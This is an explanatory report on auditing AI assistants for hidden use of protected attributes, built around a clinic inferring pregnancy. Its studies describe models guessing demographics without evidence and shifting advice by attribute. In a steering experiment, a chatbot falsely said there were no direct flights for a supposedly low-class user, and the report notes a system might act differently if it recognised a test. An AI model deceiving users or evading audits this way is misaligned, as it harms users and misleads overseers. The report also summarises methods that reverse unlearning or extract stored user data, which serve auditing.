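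General models can locate photographs too. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol on 5,000 street-level images, and they named the right country for 66% and 58% of them, respectively. On 4,536 Flickr photographs, they came within a kilometre 24% and 17% of the time. These public photographs may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that less distinctive scenes are harder to locate, so a photograph of a hospital corridor would probably reveal less than a holiday picture.

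Jiang and colleagues' main finding was a flaw in the standard tests. Specialised location software outscored the general models, but 98% of the street-level test images came from photographers who had also supplied training images. One specialised system, PLONK, named the right country 73% of the time, but only 47% after the researchers retrained it without those photographers. Removing the same number of images at random had made almost no difference, so PLONK had partly learned to recognise who took a picture. When the training and test photographers were kept separate, the two general models ranked first and second.

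A clinic that fine-tunes a model could have the same problem. If one midwife wrote letters in both the training and test records, the model might learn to associate her letterhead with pregnancy and only appear to infer pregnancies from medicines. The clinic should therefore keep all of a patient's records, and preferably all of a department's, in either the training set or the test set.

### Guesses without evidence

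A model can also guess without evidence. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked each model to infer the author's gender, race, social status, location and education. None of the questions contained evidence about its author, so the right response was to abstain.

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 nearly always abstained. Some models tended to abstain only on the most obvious attributes. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but assigned an education level to more than 95% of the authors. Most models treated the typical author as a white, well-educated man from a city.

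These rates measure the models' willingness to guess, not their ability to infer. Some models may have guessed only because the prompt asked for an inference. When Panda and colleagues added an instruction to abstain, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though many about education remained. Such an instruction changes what a model reports, but not what it is able to infer. GPT-5's caution likewise doesn't show what it could infer from a list of medicines.

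The guesses may also have affected the answers. Three models' ordinary answers were slightly closer to the answers they wrote for an author of the gender they had guessed than to those for the other gender. However, the topic could have influenced both the guess and the answer.

The clinic should add some records with no sign of pregnancy either way and count how often the assistant guesses anyway.

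### Inferences from accumulated memory

If the assistant has a memory, the test should include what it has saved. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from American census data, including income, race and disability. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users in 80 sessions with an assistant. Summaries of the sessions existed in both conditions, but the assistant could consult those from earlier sessions in only one. The assistant's model then inferred the attributes from all the summaries. The table gives the percentage it got right, weighted so that closely related attributes count for less.

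| Assistant's model | With memory | With memory, no direct statements | Without memory | With memory, inferred by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56 | 51 | 51 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 58 | 57 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 | 51 | 50 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60 | 54 | 55 | 67 |

For the second column of figures, the researchers blocked user messages that stated an attribute outright. Scores fell by only five to seven points, so most of the correct answers did not depend on such statements. But the models probably got many of them by guessing common values. When the researchers also blocked messages that narrowed an attribute down, the models without memory still scored between 43% and 46%. The figures in the table are therefore best compared with a baseline somewhere in the forties.

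Memory made a difference because it changed the conversations. An assistant that had noted a user's changing shifts would later assume the user worked shifts, and the user would confirm it and add a detail. When Kaneko and colleagues removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute, users later disclosed it less often, and the reduction was about twice what the effect on the next message alone would predict. The gap between the two conditions generally widened over time. A test based on one appointment would therefore underestimate what an assistant with a memory could infer after a year.

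The last column shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered five to eight points more from the same summaries than the assistants' own models did, so a poor result on a first attempt proves little about how much can be inferred. Some of the difference may be due to reasoning, because Gemini could reason at length before answering and the assistants' models could not. Someone who stole the summaries could also learn more from them than the assistant's own model inferred under these conditions.

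Simulated users may reveal more or less than real ones. In a small pilot, eight people used an assistant for 30 sessions and tried not to state any of eight attributes. The model still correctly inferred between three and six of the attributes for each person. For seven of the eight people, it correctly inferred at least one attribute they did not remember stating.

### Removing the ability

If the assistant can infer a pregnancy, the clinic might ask the vendor to remove that ability. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but it often hides the knowledge instead. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that a model could score 0% on the material it was supposed to have forgotten, even though that knowledge could be fully restored.

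Fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that unlearning suppressed. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), unlearning lowered one model's score on questions about hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%. After 25 steps of fine-tuning, the score was back up to 61.0%. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but offered little protection, since the model still reached 58.4% after 100 steps.

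The result matters even if the clinic doesn't expect anyone to attack its assistant this way, because knowledge that returns so easily was probably never gone, and the model might use it to choose a date even while failing to answer questions about it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) showed that fine-tuning on harmless, separate data can also bring forgotten content back, so a vendor's routine update could accidentally undo the unlearning. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely researchers use the term "unlearning", recommends comparing recovery with that of a model retrained without the material, and testing abilities that depend on the forgotten material. For the clinic, such a test could mean asking which drugs the patient should avoid as well as whether she is pregnant.

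A vendor could instead keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text. Their largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Performance dropped slightly in biology, with no noticeable loss elsewhere. Undoing this filtering took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning.

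In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained the model at intervals to get worse at predicting some of them. The table compares this "suppression" with other methods for a model with about a billion parameters. The first column of figures shows how much medical text is needed to restore the model's ability to predict medical papers. The others show the increase in *loss* on test questions compared with a model trained on everything. Loss rises as a model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

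| Method | Text needed for recovery (million tokens) | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Filtering words | 0.23 | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Undoing suppression took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone, while unlearning added little protection. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. Every method also damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine, much more than its general knowledge. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a model that handles images, where the method that best resisted recovery attacks also greatly reduced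 general ability.

Removing knowledge would do more harm at the clinic, because its assistant needs the related knowledge. The texts that explain which drugs damage hearing also explain what folic acid is for. If the vendor removed medical knowledge, the assistant would be useless. If it removed only knowledge of pregnancy, the assistant would be dangerous if the hospital also used it to check prescriptions. These experiments also removed knowledge of a subject, which is easier to define than the ability to draw one conclusion about a patient.

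Even if the removal succeeds, the assistant might regain the knowledge during an appointment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than unlearned models usually withstand. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. If the assistant looked up folic acid in the hospital's drug database and read that women take it in early pregnancy, it could then make the inference.

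## Testing whether outputs change with the protected attribute

The clinic's assistant can probably infer a pregnancy from a list of medicines, and the vendor cannot safely remove that ability. The clinic therefore needs evidence that the inference doesn't change what the assistant produces. In a *paired test*, a tester gives the system two inputs that differ only in cues to the protected attribute and checks whether the output changes. The test doesn't require access to the model's hidden states, so a regulator with an ordinary account can also run it.

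For the follow-up dates, the test has four steps:

1. Write two versions of a patient's record. One lists folic acid and a nausea tablet, and the other lists an asthma inhaler and a cream for athlete's foot.
2. Keep everything else the same, including her age, her hearing tests, the order of the entries and the date she started each medicine.
3. Submit each version several times, always in a new session, and record which of the four dates the assistant proposes.
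4. Compare how often the date differs between the two versions with how often it differs between runs of the same version.

The last step matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same record can produce different dates.

### How many comparisons to make

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The date differs in 3% of comparisons between identical runs and in 5% of comparisons between the two versions. With n comparisons of each kind, the difference measured in standard errors is

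(0.05 − 0.03) / √(0.03 × 0.97/n + 0.05 × 0.95/n)

By convention, a result of about 2 or more counts as significant. The last column gives the chance that a test of each size would detect a real difference this large.

| Comparisons of each kind | Difference in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 1,500 | 2.8 | 80% |

A clinic that ran 200 comparisons would therefore probably find nothing, even if the assistant were changing the dates of 1 pregnant patient in 50. The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Fifty runs on each of 20 records make 1,000 comparisons, but they provide much less information than 1,000 different records would, because the assistant may treat one record the same way every time.

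The arithmetic is simpler if the date never changes, either between identical runs or when the cues are changed. If the true rate of change is p, the chance of seeing no change in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the clinic needs about 3,000 trials with no changes. If one change occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials in total.

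Random variation greatly increases the number of trials needed to show that a system stays within a limit. For the clinic's limit of 1 in 100, 300 trials are enough if the date never changes. If the date differs in 3% of comparisons between identical runs, the clinic has to show that changing the cues raises that rate by less than one percentage point. Even if changing the cues has no effect, the clinic needs about 3,600 comparisons with identical inputs and 3,600 with changed cues for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below one point.

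### Comparing with harmless edits

Even if swapping the protected attribute changes more outputs than rerunning the same input does, that is weak evidence that the model uses the attribute, because a model may react to any edit. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a sentence instead changed 14.1%, so an auditor who tested only the gender swap might have reported a serious bias.

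They then tested two Llama models on 100 patient descriptions, changing either the patient's gender or the writing style. Of 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 produced more variation in the answers than repeated runs did. Only 2 of those 14 also produced more variation than paraphrasing did, although a different statistical test may explain part of the drop. Paraphrases that altered more of the text changed more answers. For one question, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text grew from 5% to 60%. The paraphrase used for comparison should therefore alter about as much text as the edit being tested.

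The clinic could replace the inhaler and the cream with two other medicines unrelated to hearing or pregnancy. If they change the date as often as folic acid and nausea tablets do, the assistant is unstable, but the clinic has no evidence that it reacts to pregnancy in particular.

### Cues that carry other information

The assistant may have a legitimate reason to choose a later date for a patient on nausea tablets, such as the tablets' effect on balance tests. The clinic should try several cues of pregnancy, such as folic acid alone or a midwife among the patient's contacts, and see whether they also lead to later dates.

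The result of a test can depend on how it indicates the protected attribute. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. They indicated the user's race by a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. A test that used only one cue would have given a different direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

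A system can pass a paired test because it missed the cue. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement but less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. The clinic should therefore first check that the assistant can infer pregnancy from the cues the test will use. A changed output also does not prove that the model inferred the attribute. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' did, presumably because it was reacting to the wording.

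No cue for the protected attribute is perfect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) treats real conversation histories as the most realistic cue, but they also carry the most unrelated information. An explicit label carries less unrelated information but is less like the inputs the system will receive in use.

Matched inputs can also differ by accident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) checked a set of 9,450 prompts that described people of different races, ages and genders. In 91% of the groups meant to differ only in race, other wording differed too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a similar mistake in their own hiring test. In one part of the test, applicants with Black names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but those names happened to be on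 weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. A tester should use a program to list every difference between the finished inputs.

### Effects that are small or cancel out

The clinic can get stronger evidence from the same pairs by counting the direction of each change. Suppose the date changes in 50 of 1,000 pairs. Thirty of the changes are random and split evenly between earlier and later dates, while the other 20 all move the date later, for a total of 35 later and 15 earlier. *McNemar's test* compares these two counts and gives (35 − 15)/√50, or about 2.8 standard errors from an even split. This is stronger than the 2.3 in the earlier example, and it doesn't require the reruns.

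But effects in opposite directions can cancel. The assistant might postpone appointments for women in early pregnancy and bring them forward for women about to give birth. The average appointment date would barely change, and McNemar's test could detect no difference. The masked Target program hid its use of pregnancy in the same way.

An average can hide biases that run in opposite directions. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent over 83,000 invented job applications to 108 companies and found no significant average gap between men and women. But the gap varied between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some favoured men and others favoured women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which AI models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, so a test of gender alone would miss part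 of the problem. The clinic should report how many outputs changed and in which direction, and split the results by stage of pregnancy.

An effect can also be too small to change an answer. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether the person in each of 4,472 short biographies was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. However, the model's internal scores shifted consistently towards "nurse". The shift would lower a 50% chance of "professor" to about 38%, but the model's answer usually had too high a probability for the shift to change it.

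Such an effect would matter for borderline cases. Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities behind an answer, so the clinic may not be able to measure the effect directly. It could instead include test records for which two of the four dates are almost equally suitable, since a slight preference is most likely to show in those records.

### Attributes nobody thought to vary

A paired test covers only the attributes the tester chooses. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this choice. One language model read 30 sample applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decision. Other models wrote matched versions of applications for each attribute and discarded any attribute whose versions also differed in other ways. The researchers then tested each remaining attribute on up to 2,500 applications for a job, a loan or a university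 place, and compared the decisions using McNemar's test.

Across seven models, the search rediscovered effects of gender and race and found others that earlier work on the same hiring data had not tested for. QwQ-32B invited job applicants to interview 4 percentage points more often when their CVs showed better Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when the application was formally worded.

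Testing many attributes creates false alarms. With 20 attributes and a 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if none has any effect. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the threshold by the number of attributes they tested, which limits false alarms but makes small effects harder to find. Their search looked for influences that the models did not mention in their written reasoning, so it discarded those that the models often cited. The clinic would want to keep those too. The search also misses any attribute that the first model does not propose, so an audiologist and a midwife should add their own suggestions.

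### Conversation topics as proxies

Some influences on a model's answers do not look like cues to the protected attribute. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 conversations between chatbots and people who had stated facts about themselves such as age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers added questions about benefits, medicine, law, politics and salaries, 50 on each subject, to the end of each conversation and compared the answers of three models.

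The gaps between demographic groups were small. Where they were significant, recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between the two most distant groups, and the groups got different answers to at most 2.5 of 50 yes/no questions. But recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

The models probably did not work out who the users were. When the researchers asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven user attributes from a conversation, only its answers for gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The topic of the conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. The models advised people who had discussed luxury travel to ask for higher salaries and people who had discussed looking for a job to ask for lower ones. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain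 why they received slightly lower recommendations.

The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to two users.

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

The evidence that topics matter is stronger than the evidence that they act as proxies. Accounting for topic reduced the estimated influence of demographics by only about 14%. In the larger of the two collections, about three-quarters of the conversations began with a prompt the organisers supplied, so the topic was weak evidence about the user. Participants were also paid to hold these conversations, and the questions at the end did not arise naturally from what was said.

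The study suggests two checks that an auditor without internal access can add to a paired test. The first is to keep the question fixed and change the unrelated conversation before it. If the advice changes, the system is using information that the task doesn't require, which may breach purpose limitation whether or not a protected attribute is involved. The second is to compare outcomes between groups on real conversations, because swapping names would not reveal a gap caused by differences in what the groups talk about. At the clinic, an assistant that can see a patient's earlier messages might change her date after a question about airline rules, and editing her list of medicines would not expose that. Instructing the models to ignore user characteristics helped only with the political questions.

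### Recovering a hidden user model

An influence may also be spread over many answers, none of which is revealing alone. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that store information about a user, called a *user model*, and rely on it in later decisions. Its method, UMPeek, tries to recover the user model by sending the agent ordinary requests, as a restaurant or a colleague might, without asking what the agent remembers.

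UMPeek looks for choices that the request left open. If someone asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and the agent suggests only vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the pattern persists, then switches to another task, such as arranging catering. It concludes that the user is vegetarian only if later choices support this and none contradicts it.

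Li and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 1, combining how many of the stored facts UMPeek recovered with how many of its conclusions were right. In tests on four collections of invented users and three memory systems, it scored 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best of seven other methods. A smaller test showed where the information came from:

| Evidence available | Recovery score |
|---|---|
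| The first answer only | 0.003 |
| About 15 follow-up requests in a fixed order | 0.281 |
| About 15 follow-up requests, each chosen in light of earlier answers | 0.651 |

UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where it scored an average of 0.500 with no more than three requests. That test used only 20 facts per service, all of which the researchers had confirmed were stored.

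An auditor who checks one answer at a time could therefore miss almost everything. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in two defences that screen each response separately. Against them, UMPeek still recovered about 65% and 90% as much after 16 follow-up requests as it did with no defence. A third defence, much like a continuous paired test, compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without the user's information, and withholds choices once they reveal too much. It lowered the average score to 0.187 but also made the agent worse at its tasks.

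Outside auditors can use the method to investigate stored information, although more than a third of UMPeek's conclusions in the smaller test were wrong. An auditor can do better than an attacker because she can open two identical test accounts, tell only one that the user is pregnant, and send both the same series of requests, choosing each request based on the earlier answers. A consistent difference would show that the agent stored and used the fact. If the accounts behave alike, the agent may still have stored the fact without using it in any of those tasks.

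### What a pass supports

A pass means that the tester detected no dependence on this attribute for these inputs. The clinic could write, "In 3,000 pairs of records for women aged 18 to 45, replacing two unrelated medicines with folic acid and a nausea tablet never changed the proposed date. At 95% confidence, the rate of change on such records is below 0.1%." The result would not cover the wording of summaries, other signs of pregnancy or the vendor's next version of the model. It would also be weaker evidence if the assistant recognised the test and behaved differently. The theorem by Datta and colleagues implies that no test of outputs can rule out every hidden use of a proxy.

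A test that finds no disparity should be reported with the size of disparity it could have detected, as Vohra and Ravikiran do. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, mostly about job applications, loans and emergency patients, and changed the names to suggest different races and genders. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant. To check the test's sensitivity, they planted artificial disparities in the rankings of emergency patients. Their analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. The clinic could run a similar check by instructing a copy of the assistant to postpone appointments for a known share of pregnant patients.

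Vohra and Ravikiran also calculated how large an effect they could have missed. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models ranked some minority applicants 0.067 places lower. For job applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places. For loans and emergency patients, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the earlier study.

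A system that passes a careful test may still fail under other conditions. In hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran found a gap of no more than about half a percentage point between Black and white names, while Arcuschin and colleagues found differences of 3 to 5 points linked to race in five of their seven models. The second study tested older models, let them reason in writing before deciding, and used 1,336 pairings of CVs and job descriptions, whereas the first used 12 basic CVs. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so the clinic should test the version it uses, with the same settings and with records like those of its own patients.

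## Probing hidden states for the attribute

A paired test examines only the assistant's inputs and outputs. An auditor with access to the model can also train a probe, a small classifier, to detect the pregnancy from the model's hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of ways to study neural networks, warns that a hidden state can contain "leftover" information that no later step uses. So a successful probe doesn't answer the clinic's main question, which is whether the assistant uses that information.

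### Training a probe

The clinic would need records of patients whose pregnancy status it knows, and a copy of the model that exposes its hidden states. A tester would then:

1. Run the assistant on each record and save the hidden state at one layer, often at the last token before the assistant answers.
2. Set aside a fifth of the patients.
3. Use the other patients to find the weights that best separate pregnant patients from the rest.
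4. Score the probe on the patients set aside.

Most probes are *linear*, which means that they rely on a weighted sum. For a hidden state h, the probe's estimate of the probability of pregnancy is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training the probe changes only w and b, so the assistant stays exactly as it was.

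A language model's hidden state often has several thousand numbers. With only a few hundred patients, a probe can separate the training records perfectly by chance, so only its score on new patients is informative. Testing 40 layers and reporting the best one also inflates the score, unless the tester chooses the layer using one group of patients and reports the score on another.

A high probe score shows that information about the attribute is available in the hidden state. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that the score doesn't show how much that information shapes the hidden state. The clinic should ask whether the score is higher than it could get by predicting the attribute from the input alone, and whether the model uses the information the probe found.

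### Floors and ceilings

The clinic should compare a probe's score with the floor, which is what simple features such as age and sex predict without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a *ceiling*, the best prediction anyone could make from the whole input, and places the probe's score between the two:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything the input could reveal.

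Garg tested the formula on small networks, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. Each network was given the results and sampling errors of several invented studies of the same effect, and estimated the effect. To weight the studies properly, it had to infer how much they differed for reasons other than sampling error. The probe's target was the total weight the studies should receive. Its score is R², the share of the variation in that weight that it explains, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The floor is the score from predicting that weight using the sampling errors alone.

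| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| With more sampling error | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

In the second row, U is (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09), or about 0.82. The raw score fell by more than a third because the noisier studies revealed less about the target. The probe still recovered about the same share of what was available, so the lower score doesn't show that the network's hidden states had become less informative.

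The gap between floor and ceiling, which Garg calls *headroom*, can disappear in two ways. The floor rises to the ceiling if simple features reveal the attribute, for example if every pregnant patient in the sample takes folic acid and nobody else does. The ceiling can also fall to the floor if the input reveals nothing beyond those features, for example because the tester removed the list of medicines. In both cases, the tester can learn almost nothing from the probe's score about what the model can infer.

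The choice of floor depends on the question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe classifies 88% of patients correctly in a balanced sample and the ceiling is 100%. If the floor is the 60% accuracy achieved from age alone, U is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70, so the hidden state contains much more than age. If the floor is the 87% accuracy of a simple classifier that counts the words in the list of medicines, U is 0.01/0.13, or about 0.08, and there is little sign that the model has combined the medicines into something new. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors when none is clearly right.

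### Probes for a chatbot user's attributes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the best-known probes for personal attributes in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They lacked real conversations with reliable labels, so they generated 13,900 conversations by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 play users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters.

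For "reading" probes, Chen and colleagues added the start of a sentence about the user's attribute to the end of the conversation and took the hidden state at the end of that added text. For "control" probes, which they used to change the model's behaviour, they took the hidden state at the end of the user's last message. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which they took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

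Garg calculated a baseline for the same conversations using a classifier that counted only words, pairs of words and short strings of letters. The figures are shares of correct answers.

| Attribute | Most common answer | Reading probe | Control probe | Word and letter counts | Counts, tested on the other model's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
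| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | none given |
| Social class | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe's score fell within the margin of error of the counts' score, and every control probe scored below the counts. The counts did about as well when Garg used only the user's messages, so the clues were in what the invented users wrote. For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's. The lower scores suggest that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style of playing each kind of user.

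The chatbot may still have an internal model of its user. A model told to play a teenager will mention homework, so the text alone reveals the attribute and leaves a probe almost no room to do better. Garg concludes only that these accuracies cannot show whether the chatbot has such a model, and that a proper test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Changing the wording between training and testing can help rule out wording as the explanation for a probe's accuracy. Garg also re-examined probes for whether a statement is true, training on comparisons of numbers and testing on Spanish translations. Predictions from word and letter counts were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probes were right 97% of the time, so the wording could not explain the probes' result. For the clinic, a similar test would train the probe on lists of medicines and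 test it on letters that suggest pregnancy in other ways.

Chen and colleagues also had evidence that doesn't depend on the floor. They added a multiple of a control probe's weights to the hidden states while the model was answering, a technique called *steering*. They asked 30 questions per attribute and had GPT-4 match the answers to the attributes they had set. It was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. In one case, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after they set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

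Steering shows that the model's answers *can* depend on these directions in the hidden state. It is weaker evidence that they do in ordinary use, because the researchers may have pushed the hidden states further than any real conversation would. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) partly avoids this problem by measuring how far implicit cues move the hidden states without steering, and whether the answers change in proportion.

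Results with real people are less impressive. Nineteen people tried the dashboard, and after six turns the probes were right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 had degrees, at least 17 were in the "adult" category and 11 were women. Someone who knew the group's make-up and guessed that everyone was an adult woman with a degree would have been right at least 82% of the time.

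Neplenbroek and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also trained linear probes on conversations with real people. They kept each person's conversations on the same side of the train/test split, so that a probe could not score well by recognising someone's style. The probes mostly beat simple guessing in the later layers, but the best F1 scores were only about 0.4 for several groups of unequal size and 0.7 for two groups of equal size. The two studies used different models, so real conversations may not explain the whole drop from Chen and colleagues' scores.

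In one anecdote from the dashboard study, a chatbot offered dresses to a man who had asked for advice on clothes, and the dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as a woman. The classification was wrong but seemed to match the chatbot's behavior. A tester who scores probes only against the truth about each person would miss cases like this, in which a system acts on a false inference.

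### Race in chest X-rays

Medical imaging researchers have argued for several years over whether a successful probe shows that a model uses the attribute. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do, and achieved AUCs between 0.96 and 0.99. They could not find the source of the signal. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a network given one-ninth of each image often did nearly as well as one given the whole image. The study appeared in a journal the next year as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

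Those networks were trained to predict race. *Reading Race* also tested whether diagnostic networks encode race. It took a network trained to detect disease, froze its weights and replaced its last layer with one trained to predict race. This linear probe on the last hidden state reached AUCs of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients. The paper concluded that diagnostic models probably learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

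Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that the test cannot support the claim about decisions. They repeated the test with four networks on one of the same X-ray collections. The table gives the AUC for recognising each group.

| Training before the test | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
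| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it cannot have learned to use race to diagnose patients. Yet its features predicted race as well as the diagnostic network's did. Even a network with random weights preserved much of the information about race. *Reading Race* reported somewhat higher scores, but it used a different collection of X-rays, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in this table.

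The same objection applies to Song and Shmatikov's probe for race on a gender classifier trained on faces of a single race. Without the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network, we can't tell how much of the probe's accuracy came from the classifier learning about gender.

Glocker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that sorts objects by colour. The network may compute features that a new last layer could also use to identify the objects' shapes, even though the network doesn't use shape to sort them. A probe for shape would then be right every time.

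The last layer of a diagnostic network scores a disease by computing w·h, the sum of the numbers in the hidden state h weighted by w. If two groups' hidden states differ by δ, their disease scores differ by w·δ. A probe can succeed whenever δ is large enough to detect, even if w·δ is zero and the score is unaffected. Glocker and colleagues' main network had 1,024 numbers in its last hidden state, so the state can change in 1,023 independent directions without affecting a given disease score.

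Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that race and disease shared a direction in the network's hidden states. Plots of the main directions of variation separated healthy patients from sick ones but showed no obvious pattern by race. Statistical tests found some differences in the outputs, including the score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients. The network was also worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients, even after the researchers balanced the test set for age and rates of disease. The same balancing largely removed another disparity, in how often the network wrongly called a patient healthy. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but acknowledged that their methods could miss a weak effect.

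Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, interpret the evidence so far as showing that diagnostic networks learn to rely on race "only to a minor degree, if at all". In their experiment, a probe on a diagnostic network reached an AUC of just 0.64 for race. They used only frontal X-rays, kept one image per patient and randomly varied the training images, all of which earlier work had linked to less bias. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on X-rays from another hospital, with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference on X-rays from the original hospital.

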